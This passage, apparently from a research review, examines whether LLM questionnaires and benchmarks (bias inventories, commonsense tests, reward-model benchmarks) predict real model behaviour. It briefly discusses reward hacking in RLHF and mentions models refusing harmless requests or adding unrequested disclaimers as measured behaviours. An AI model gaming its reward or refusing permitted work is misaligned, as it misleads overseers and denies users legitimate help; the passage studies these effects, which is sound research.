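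This would explain how a questionnaire can pass the first two checks and fail the third. A model that has learned to reject offensive statements will reject them under most wordings, so its answers will be consistent. It will also reject sexist and racist statements alike, so models that have learned this more thoroughly will score lower on both tests, and the tests will correlate even if neither is linked to behaviour. The behaviour scores offer some support for this explanation, because ranking the 16 models on their letters and on their housing advice gives a correlation of only about 0.10. If a general level of prejudice produced the questionnaire scores, the two behaviours would probably correlate more strongly, though with 16 models the true correlation could be much higher.

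The hypothesis is still untested here. A direct test would compare models before and after this kind of training to see whether their answers change while their behaviour stays the same, but Jung and colleagues mostly used models that had already been trained this way. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which gave seven questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English, lists several other things a score may reflect, including the prompt's framing and uncertainty about whether a question written for humans applies to an AI system.

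The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the correlations were negative instead of zero, but model size might. Jung and colleagues noticed that, within a family, larger models tended to have better racism scores on the questionnaire but a larger racial gap in housing advice. Across the 14 models whose size is public, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) correlates with the gap at about 0.79. A small model may have learned too little about Chicago's neighbourhoods to steer anyone towards the rich ones, and too little about social norms to reject every offensive statement. In that case the negative correlation would mostly reflect the difference between small and large models, and might disappear among models of similar size. This explanation is speculative, since the pattern was visible in the data before anyone calculated the 0.79. If the correlation held up on new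 models, parameter count, which developers often publish, would predict the racial gap far better than the questionnaire does.

Evidence from people cannot show that the sexism inventory predicts how language models treat women. In humans, higher scores on the inventory go with worse evaluations of female job candidates, and the correlations among models' scores resemble those among people's. But the first finding is about people's behaviour and the second is about models' answers, so neither is about models' behaviour. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why such arguments fail: two well-supported inferences cannot be joined if the second does not start from the conclusion of the first.

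### More specific questions

Perhaps the questionnaires were too general. In people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20, while the intention to do something correlates with doing it at about 0.47. Even if a questionnaire's scores correlated with models' behaviour at 0.47, a study of 16 models would miss the relationship more than half the time.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested general and specific questions on 11 models. The general questions came from the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits. The specific ones asked about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. For each model, they varied settings such as the wording of the standing instructions, which gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour.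 This tested whether one model's answers and behaviour change together, whereas Jung and colleagues compared different models.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three of the four tasks, about as high as in people. The best Big Five traits had correlations of 0.06 to 0.07. Users don't normally start a conversation with a questionnaire, so Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the test with the two parts in separate conversations. The last column of the table shows how well each behaviour correlated with itself across the two set-ups.

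| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Going along with others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When the questionnaire was no longer in view, a model's answers were still linked to its behavior on honesty, but not on going along with others. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had worked as a weak instruction for going along with others, since a model that had just rated a policy tended to adopt it. Without it, the model behaved differently, although its answers were fairly stable.

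For implicit bias, the relationship was reversed in both set-ups, so a model's word associations were more stereotyped when its answers expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. The result resembles the negative correlations that Jung and colleagues found, and differences in model size can't explain it, because each comparison involves only one model.

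Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, had a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models personas (short descriptions of a character to play) made their answers more consistent in most cases, but it didn't restore the link to behaviour for any of the other nine. A developer who wants to use self-reports would have to validate them separately for each model and each behaviour, so they would save much less work.

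The questionnaires may also fail to predict models' behavior because they describe humans. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem by writing 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models' answers formed five highly reliable scales. But the scales' average correlation with 151 people's ratings of the models' actual responses was only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Four of the five scales' correlations remained near zero after correcting for inconsistency among the raters.

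The exception was verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40. Response length is easy to observe, and neither long nor short answers are offensive, so models may be under less pressure to describe themselves in one particular way. That would fit the training hypothesis, but a single scale is weak evidence, and 0.40 is right at the significance threshold for 25 models.

Contreras also found that using language models as judges to save money can mislead researchers. On the responsiveness scale, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of AI judges but only 0.18 with those of humans. A study that used only AI judges would have concluded that the self-reports predicted behaviour fairly well.

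Larger samples are feasible. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. In a sample that size, a correlation of 0.13 would be significant if the models were independent, and a correlation of about 0.28 would be significant if each family counted only once. A housing or reference-letter test with that many models could show whether the negative correlations are real and whether they persist among models of the same size.

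## Commonsense benchmarks and the tasks they should predict

Gevers and Daelemans tested four commonsense benchmarks against eight tasks that need the same everyday knowledge. The benchmarks predicted results well on two tasks, and poorly or in the wrong direction on most of the others. The sexism and racism questionnaires also predicted models' behaviour poorly, perhaps because models learn to give acceptable answers. That problem should not affect commonsense benchmarks, because each question has a right answer and sounding acceptable doesn't raise the score.

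### The benchmarks and the tasks

In WinoGrande, a model chooses which of two words fits a blank. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues built it in *WinoGrande* (2019) as a larger, harder successor to a set of 273 puzzles. In one of the older puzzles, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader must work out that "it" is the trophy. In HellaSwag, a model chooses how a scene continues. In an example from the paper that introduced it, *HellaSwag* (2019), a bearded man talks to the camera and pulls faces. In the right answer he picks up a razor and starts shaving, and in a wrong one he eats on a ladder. Social IQA covers people's intentions and reactions, and Physical IQA covers the use of objects.

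The 23 models came from six families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT) and had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Gevers and Daelemans calculated the probability each model assigned to each answer option, adjusted for the option's length, and counted the most probable option as the model's choice. They didn't ask the models to write answers.

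They scored most tasks by accuracy, which is the share of right answers, and by *macro-F1*. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each possible answer, then averages the results so that rare answers count as much as common ones. If the right answer on a yes-or-no task is "yes" 80% of the time, a model that always picks "yes" has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of 0.44.

The last two columns of the table show how well the benchmarks predicted each task, using a measure called R², where 1 is perfect.

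| Task | Questions | What the model must work out | R², accuracy | R², macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | about 192 | Where a character thinks an object is | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TRIP | about 100 | Whether a series of physical events makes sense | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Presupposition | about 201 | What a sentence takes for granted | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| TimeDial | 60 | Which time expression fits a conversation | positive | – |
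| Implicature | about 121 | What a speaker implies | not positive | positive |
| Indirect Requests | about 64 | Whether a remark is really a request | not positive | positive |
| SARC7 | about 100 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | negative | negative |
| CEI | 31 | What a speaker feels | negative | negative |

### Predicting a family left out of the fit

Models in the same family share much of their training data and design, so predicting a fifth Qwen model is too easy a test for a formula fitted to four others. Gevers and Daelemans therefore fitted a ridge regression to five families, used it to predict every model in the sixth, and repeated this until each family had been left out once.

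Their baseline formula used only a model's size and its average score on three control benchmarks that don't test common sense. These were BLiMP (grammar), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), and the algebra, logic and college mathematics parts of MMLU-Redux. They then added the average score on the original commonsense benchmarks, the repaired versions, or both. The table shows whichever of these three additions did best on each task, so its figures slightly overstate how well the commonsense benchmarks predict performance.

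R² compares a formula's errors with those of someone who predicts the average for every model:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the formula) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

If the formula's errors are larger than the average's, R² is negative. It has no lower limit. Suppose three models from an unseen family score 50%, 60% and 70% on a task:

| Predictions | Sum of squared errors | R² |
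|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60 (the average) | 200 | 0 |
| 55, 60, 65 | 50 | 0.75 |
| 70, 60, 50 | 800 | −3 |
| 70, 80, 90 | 1,200 | −5 |

The predictions in the last row put the models in the right order but have the worst R², because they are all 20 points too high. A negative R² therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark ranks models badly. On the sarcasm task, SARC7, higher benchmark scores tended to go with higher accuracy, and many of these correlations were statistically significant. But the formula still couldn't predict how high an unseen model family would score.

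A positive R² can mislead in the opposite way, because a regression can give a benchmark a negative weight. This probably happened on Implicature and Indirect Requests, the two tasks on which the formula worked for macro-F1 but not for accuracy. On Implicature, several benchmarks had significant negative correlations with macro-F1, and some correlations for Indirect Requests were negative too. If the formula did predict worse results for models with better benchmark scores, someone who picked the model with the highest score would tend to get one that did worse on the task.

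The results for False Beliefs and TRIP are much better, since the correlations there were also positive. Gevers and Daelemans report that adding commonsense scores raised R² for accuracy by 0.77 on False Beliefs and 0.41 on TRIP. The False Beliefs gain looks larger than it is because the baseline formula, with an R² of about −0.28, did worse than predicting the average. Compared with predicting the average, the gain is 0.48.

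The baseline may also have been weaker than necessary because the formula averaged MMLU-Redux, which predicted False Beliefs notably well by itself, with the other two controls. Comparing the commonsense benchmarks with MMLU-Redux alone would be a harder test of whether they add anything.

### What remains after controlling for size and general ability

A *partial correlation* estimates how much of the relationship between a benchmark and a task is left after accounting for shared causes such as model size. With a single control z, the partial correlation between x and y is

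(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose scores on a benchmark and a task correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.75 with model size. Controlling for size, the partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.5625)/0.4375, or 0.09, so size accounts for nearly all of the relationship.

Gevers and Daelemans controlled for size, family and the control benchmarks together. They converted the scores to ranks, used the controls to predict each model's rank on the benchmark and on the task, and correlated the prediction errors. Eight benchmarks (four original and four repaired) and eight tasks give 64 correlations, of which about three would look significant by chance even if every benchmark were useless. None was significant after they corrected for this.

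That doesn't show that the true partial correlations are zero. With only 23 models, and controls that reduce the effective sample further, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even without the correction. If the correction covered all 64 pairs and only one relationship was real, its partial correlation would have had to be about 0.75 or higher. Some of the estimates were large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP, and a study with more models might confirm them.

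If everyday knowledge is part of what makes a model generally capable, then controlling for general capability also removes some of the common sense. This doesn't matter to someone choosing a model, because a benchmark can be useful to them even if it works only by tracking general ability. But it matters a lot for the claim that HellaSwag measures common sense specifically, which the partial correlations don't support.

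Overall, the benchmarks correlated more weakly with tasks that matched their subject than with tasks that didn't. If they measured separate skills, Social IQA should predict the social tasks best, and Physical IQA and HellaSwag should predict the physical ones. The physical tasks came closest to this pattern, though not consistently, and the social tasks fitted it in only one of two comparisons. The four original benchmarks also had an average correlation of about 0.92 with one another, which suggests that they mostly measure one general ability.

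### Choosing a model by its benchmark score

Gevers and Daelemans also measured how many places, on average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task. To compare the top three models on each, they used the *Jaccard score*, which is the number of models in both top threes divided by the number in either. It is 0.20 if the lists share one model and 0.50 if they share two. The table gives averages over the eight tasks, with models ranked by accuracy. The last row shows what two unrelated rankings of 23 models would produce.

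| Benchmark | Rank correlation | Places moved | Top-three Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical IQA | 0.38 | 5.7 | 0.21 |
| WinoGrande | 0.34 | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag | 0.34 | 5.9 | 0.10 |
| Social IQA | 0.28 | 6.3 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated rankings | 0 | 7.7 | 0.08 |

A shift of about six places is only a modest improvement on 7.7. No benchmark, original or repaired, had an average Jaccard score above 0.25, so a benchmark's top three models would typically include about one of the best three for the task. HellaSwag was hardly better than chance at identifying the top three, although its overall correlation was as high as WinoGrande's. Results for macro-F1 were mostly worse.

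These averages combine tasks that the benchmarks predict well with tasks that they don't. WinoGrande's rank correlation with False Beliefs was 0.88, high enough to be useful for shortlisting. But WinoGrande is a test of which word fits a blank, and nobody could have told from the test itself that it would predict results on False Beliefs but not on Implicature.

### Repaired benchmarks

The four benchmarks have well-documented faults. *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025) found duplicated questions, ambiguous wording and implausible answers in Social IQA. HellaSwag may be worse. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. Claude judged that about 40% had ungrammatical prompts and that 21% had more than one equally good answer. When the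 researchers showed ten models only the answer options, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same on average.

Chizhov and colleagues then removed questions with bad grammar, nonsense, several good answers or options of very different lengths. They also removed those that most of the models could answer without seeing the question. The remaining 1,525 questions form GoldenSwag. Small models scored lower on it than on HellaSwag, and large ones scored higher.

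Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable sign that the repaired versions of HellaSwag (GoldenSwag), Social IQA and Physical IQA predicted other tasks better than the originals did. If the faults were what stopped HellaSwag from predicting those tasks, GoldenSwag should have predicted them better. Using the repaired benchmarks' average together with the originals' average rarely predicted better than using the better of the two alone.

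The only clear difference was that WinoGrande correlated more strongly with False Beliefs (0.883) than its repaired version, WinoWhat, did (0.351). Gevers and Daelemans helped create WinoWhat, so they had little reason to want this result.

WinoWhat rewrites each WinoGrande sentence so that the blank comes at the end. With the original sentences, researchers usually fill the blank with each option and compare how probable the model finds the words that follow, so a model can do well by noticing which version reads more naturally. In WinoWhat, no words follow the blank, and the researchers compare the options themselves. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, found that every model they tested did worse on the new sentences. The Pythia models show why this might hurt prediction:

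| Pythia model size | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 54% | 60% | 61% | 63% |
| WinoWhat | 53% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

Four OPT models scored between 53% and 58% on WinoWhat, where guessing would score 50%. WinoGrande scores put the four in order of size, but WinoWhat scores barely distinguish them from one another or from guessing. With roughly 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the order of the eight models on WinoWhat is partly noise. All eight were among the 23 in the later study. WinoWhat might do better with a set of stronger models.

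Removing bad questions doesn't help the other benchmarks either. One reason is that bad questions can lower every model's score without changing the models' order. GoldenSwag widened the gap between small and large models but left their order nearly the same, so its average rank correlation with the tasks hardly changed.

Some faults in a benchmark may even help it predict. A model that picks the right ending in HellaSwag without seeing the question is probably good at recognising fluent, sensible English. HellaSwag wasn't built to test that skill, but the skill could well be useful on other language tasks. A repair that stops the benchmark from measuring it would also remove any predictive value it added.

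The benchmark's errors may also be too small to matter. Random error in two measures multiplies the correlation between them by √(reliability of one × reliability of the other). If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.30 with a task, raising its reliability to 0.99 would raise the correlation only to 0.31. In that case the effort would be better spent on the task.

### The weakest of the eight tasks

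CEI, on which every formula had a negative R², is the best example of a task that needs this effort. Each of its 300 scenes describes a social situation, and the task is to choose which of eight emotions a speaker feels. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) had three trained annotators label each scene. In one, someone whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says that it's fine and that they'll make dinner again themselves. One annotator chose sadness, one surprise and one joy.

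All three agreed on only 14% of scenes. Their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 depending on the type of scene, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chun and colleagues argue that such remarks have several valid readings and that the disagreement is informative. If so, the majority label is a poor answer key. The seven models they tested matched it about 25% of the time.

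Gevers and Daelemans removed the scenes with ambiguous labels. The remaining 31 are presumably clearer, but they are too few to rank 23 models. A model that would get 25% right in the long run could score anywhere from 10% to 40%. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability of a 31-question test would be only about 0.29, and even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.54 with the results. With 300 equally clear questions, the reliability would be about 0.80, and an observed correlation of 0.30 would rise to about 0.50. The failure on CEI is therefore very weak evidence about the commonsense benchmarks. The failure on Implicature is harder to attribute to noise, because that task has about 121 questions and noise alone doesn't usually produce several significant negative correlations.

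### Old models and a shared scoring method

All 23 models date from 2022 to 2024 and are small or weak by the standards of 2026. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. The models vary very widely in ability, which normally makes prediction easier, so the poor results on most tasks are more striking. The strongest models would have much less room to differ. GPT-4 had already scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, compared with 94% for people, according to figures that Gevers and colleagues collected. The narrower range of scores would probably weaken the correlations.

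The wide range also casts some doubt on the best results. Nine of the models are Pythia and OPT models, which are older than the rest and were not trained to follow instructions. If these nine ranked below the other 14 on both a benchmark and a task, and the order within each group were random, the rank correlation would still average about 0.72. WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs is higher, at 0.88, and the two groups probably overlap, so the benchmark must be doing more than separating old models from new ones. But some of its success may come from the difference between the groups. Leaving out one family at a time doesn't remove this effect, because the OPT models are still in the fit when the formula predicts the Pythia models. Controlling for release date or type of training would help settle the question.

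False Beliefs and TRIP also resemble the benchmarks more than the other tasks do. In a typical false-belief question, as described in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), someone moves an object while a character isn't watching, and the task is to say where the character thinks it is. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that both tasks transferred well because, like the benchmarks, they require picking the option that fits a described situation. But even a close resemblance doesn't guarantee transfer. In the HellaSwag paper, models trained on the benchmark's predecessor, SWAG, got 28% right on the HellaSwag questions drawn from the how-to site WikiHow, where guessing would get 25%.

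All eight tasks are themselves tests, and Gevers and Daelemans scored them in much the same way as the benchmarks, by comparing the probabilities of fixed options. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it may make the benchmarks look more predictive than they would be of the answers that models write for users. The scoring method can change a model's results considerably. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) reports improvements of up to 24% on Social IQA when models see all the options together instead of having each one scored separately. The scoring method can also change which model wins. Chizhov and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B beat Qwen 2.5 32B on HellaSwag by 87% to 84% when they scored the probability of each ending, but lost by 86% to 92% when they asked the models to choose an answer and write its number.

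## Reward-model benchmarks and the models trained on them

Gevers and Daelemans used 23 existing models, so differences in size, age and training could have affected both the benchmark scores and the task results. Researchers can avoid this problem when they study *reward models*, which are AI models that give numerical ratings to a language model's answers based on their quality. Developers use these ratings to train the language model or to choose among its answers. Researchers can therefore train copies of one language model with different reward models, keep everything else the same, and see which copy performs best. Apart from random variation, any difference must come from the reward models.

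In these experiments, a reward model's benchmark score predicts fairly well how good it is at picking the best of several answers, but is much less reliable at predicting how good a language model trained with it will be.

### From pairs of answers to a score

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and have people, or other AI models, mark the better one. The reward model then learns to give each answer a reward, r, such that the probability that answer A is better than answer B is

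1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%.

A benchmark for reward models uses the same kind of pairs. Its score is usually *accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher reward. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy is like an AUC, except that both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The benchmark has predictive validity only if reward models with higher accuracy also lead to better language models, so a test of its validity counts each reward model as one case.

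Developers use reward models in two main ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as only reranking answers, and the language model doesn't change. In *reinforcement learning*, a training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely, the language model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard algorithm for this.

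The most direct way to test candidate reward models would be to train a language model with each one, but this takes longer than running a benchmark, which takes minutes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that such training is also expensive and noisy, and that the result may depend on the algorithm and settings.

### The first benchmark and two tests of it

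*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used reward-model benchmark, with about 3,000 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety. Each prompt has one better and one worse answer. Two studies later that year tested whether a reward model's accuracy on such benchmarks predicts how well models trained with it perform.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used reward models in place of human judges. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model and reversed a different share of the preference labels for each, so the ten disagreed to varying degrees. Each then took a turn as the "golden" standard of quality, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they measured how much of the possible improvement the copy achieved:

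share of possible gain = (J_copy − J_start) / (J_golden − J_start)

J is the average golden reward of the answers. If the starting model scores 2, and optimising raises this to 4 with the golden reward model and to 3.5 with the copy, the copy has achieved 0.75 of the possible gain.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But copies with similar accuracy often led to different results. With PPO, choosing the most accurate copy was about as good a way to find the best result as always getting the second best of nine. The figures are also less certain than 90 combinations might suggest, because they come from only ten reward models. When Wen and colleagues ran PPO again with apparently the same settings, the correlation was 0.48.

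Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested nine reward models that did well on RewardBench by having people compare language models trained with them. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model rated them all. For each prompt, the researchers paired the reward model's highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs using DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes the higher-rated answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

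The nine trained models had ratings from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four rated below the original, but by less than the margin of error. Frick and colleagues had built a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), partly from 16,038 earlier votes on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on those votes was the best predictor of the nine models' ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

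With nine cases, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues found this predictor by comparing many measures. PPE also had an advantage because it used votes from the same website that supplied the outcome. The negative result for RewardBench is just as uncertain, but it has a plausible explanation. Researchers later found that RewardBench scores matched scores on a newer benchmark less closely for other developers' reward models than for the researchers' own models. This suggests that some developers had tuned their models to RewardBench.

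### Picking answers and training models

The newer benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on them, compared with 50% when there are two answers. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so the benchmark is less likely to share questions with the outcome tests.

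Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling. A language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the test results. With 113 reward models, the sampling error is small. However, the researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the reward models had little to choose between. The correlation may therefore be lower for a developer who works with a stronger model.

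They then used 17 reward models to train Tulu with PPO. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1 on the nine tests that measured the outcome. In the table, "matched" means the reward model was built from a Tulu model and trained on the same kind of prompts used in the PPO training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Result after PPO | Best-of-16 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, decent to good | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
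| Matched, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Mismatched | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 | 49.2–56.4 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, was also the best at picking answers. But when Malik and colleagues used it for PPO, Tulu improved by only 0.4 points. A matched reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark improved Tulu by 6.1 points.

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models. Without the three weak ones, it is about −0.72, though the correlation with best-of-16 results for the remaining 14 is still 0.65. The benchmark can identify very bad reward models, but among the rest, the mismatched ones have high scores and poor PPO results. The PPO results of the nine decent or good matched models differ by only 1.2 points, so there is almost nothing to predict within that group.

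Other benchmarks have the same problem. Across these 14 reward models, scores on the original RewardBench have a correlation of about −0.81 with the PPO results. Accuracy on PPE's human votes has a correlation of about −0.29, although its correlation with the outcome reached 0.77 in the experiment by Frick and colleagues. The two experiments differed in training algorithm, language model and outcome, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that a correlation found with one set-up will hold in another.

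Best-of-N results can be harder to predict than PPO results. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both were higher than those of existing benchmarks, but they are too weak to support the paper's claim that accuracy on its benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer training. Even 0.37 would be hard to distinguish from zero with fewer than about 29 reward models.

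### Single domains and their average

PPE also includes five sets of answers that a program can mark as right or wrong. Frick and colleagues found that the maths set was the best individual predictor of users' votes. The table gives correlations calculated from their published accuracies for the nine reward models.

| Accuracy on | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.75 |
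| General knowledge | 0.49 |
| Coding | 0.41 |
| Following instructions | 0.16 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.15 |
| Average of the five | 0.60 |

The average predicts better than four of the five domains but worse than maths alone, as would be expected if the weaker domains dilute a strong one. However, nine cases are too few to show that maths is really better than the average, and few people would have guessed that a maths test would best predict which chatbot the public prefers. Someone picking one domain at random would probably have done worse than with the average.

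A reward model's weakest domains may be more informative than its average. Frick and colleagues put their categories of human votes on a common scale and found that an accuracy score near the bottom of each reward model's range predicted ratings best, with a correlation of 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any domain. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites such evidence to argue for leaderboards designed to find shortcomings instead of averaging them away. The idea is reasonable, but with nine reward models, 0.80 is hardly different from 0.77.

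On RewardBench 2, factuality was the domain that correlated most strongly with best-of-16 results. The maths domain was especially good at predicting results on maths and coding tests. Wen and colleagues also found that, under best-of-N sampling, accuracy in a domain tended to predict results in that same domain best. Accuracy on maths pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on maths prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in the other four categories. With PPO, this advantage disappeared, and the correlation between maths accuracy and maths results was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO training because they all change the same language model.

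A narrow test can still predict a narrow outcome of reinforcement learning. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that language models trained with PPO were less biased towards style when their reward models had done better on the benchmark's hardest pairs, which test whether a reward model favours substance over style.

### Errors on the answers that training produces

If a reward model's errors were pure random noise, its accuracy would tell developers almost everything they need. Wen and colleagues worked through this case, with reward equal to true quality plus independent noise and both following bell curves. If A is the accuracy, the formula that earlier turned a correlation into a share of pairs gives

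share of a reward gain that is real = sin²(π(A − ½))

At 75% accuracy, half of any gain in reward would be a real gain in quality, and at 90%, about nine-tenths would be. Choosing answers with higher rewards would always improve quality on average, but by less than the increase in reward.

In the experiments, each copy of a golden reward model picked from more and more answers, up to 1,280. With one golden reward model, true quality hardly fell. With another, it fell for nearly every copy, including copies about as accurate as those in the first case. Noise that is independent of the answer can't cause this drop. The copies must have overrated certain kinds of answers, and a wider search found more of them. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward rises without the intended improvement.

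Such errors matter more in reinforcement learning because the language model changes during training and may come to write answers unlike any in the benchmark. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that the most predictive test pairs for best-of-N sampling matched a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO matched a very good answer with a middling one, presumably because PPO moves the language model further towards answers that score highly. A moderate penalty for moving away from the starting model also raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.48 to 0.67, although the correlation varied almost as much between two runs without a penalty.

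Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, directly tested whether it matters whose answers a benchmark uses. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the language model they were going to train and from an existing dataset of other models' answers. They used another reward model as the standard of quality, and made a sixth model from it by shrinking the gaps between its rewards without changing their order.

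| Training pairs from the language model's own answers | Accuracy on its own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Variance of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 66% | 73% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64% | 76% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 62% | 75% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| Standard with smaller gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

An ordinary benchmark measures something like the third column. Of the first five reward models, it would give the highest rank to the one trained only on the dataset, although that one was the least accurate on the language model's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the language model's own answers worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

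Wen and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on the language model's own answers. The results may differ because the two groups made their reward models differently. Reversing labels at random probably makes a reward model worse on every kind of answer, so any test would detect the decline. Changing which answers a reward model learns from makes it better on some kinds of answer and worse on others.

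### The spread of rewards

The last column of the table matters because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a language model gives one of two answers to a prompt, each half the time. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each step changes the model's preference for the better answer in proportion to

p × (r − r̄)

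where p is the answer's probability, r its reward and r̄ the average reward. If the rewards are 0.51 and 0.49, this is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, which is 40 times as large. Both reward models put the answers in the right order, so both have an accuracy of 100%, but the first one trains the language model far more slowly.

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. The minimum time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the rewards, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer. In their experiment, the perfectly accurate sixth reward model improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones did. Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the training data. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when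 measured on the language model's own answers and −0.51 when measured on the dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

Six cases can't establish how large these correlations are in general, especially since one case is artificial and strongly influences them. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the language model's own answers, so the experiment can't separate the two effects among ordinary reward models. Accuracy matters more in longer training runs, because true quality eventually plateaus or falls if the reward model is inaccurate.

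Best-of-N sampling selects the answer with the highest reward, so the size of the gaps between rewards doesn't matter. Razin and colleagues also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. This helps explain why benchmarks usually predict the results of best-of-N sampling better.

### A match with the language model

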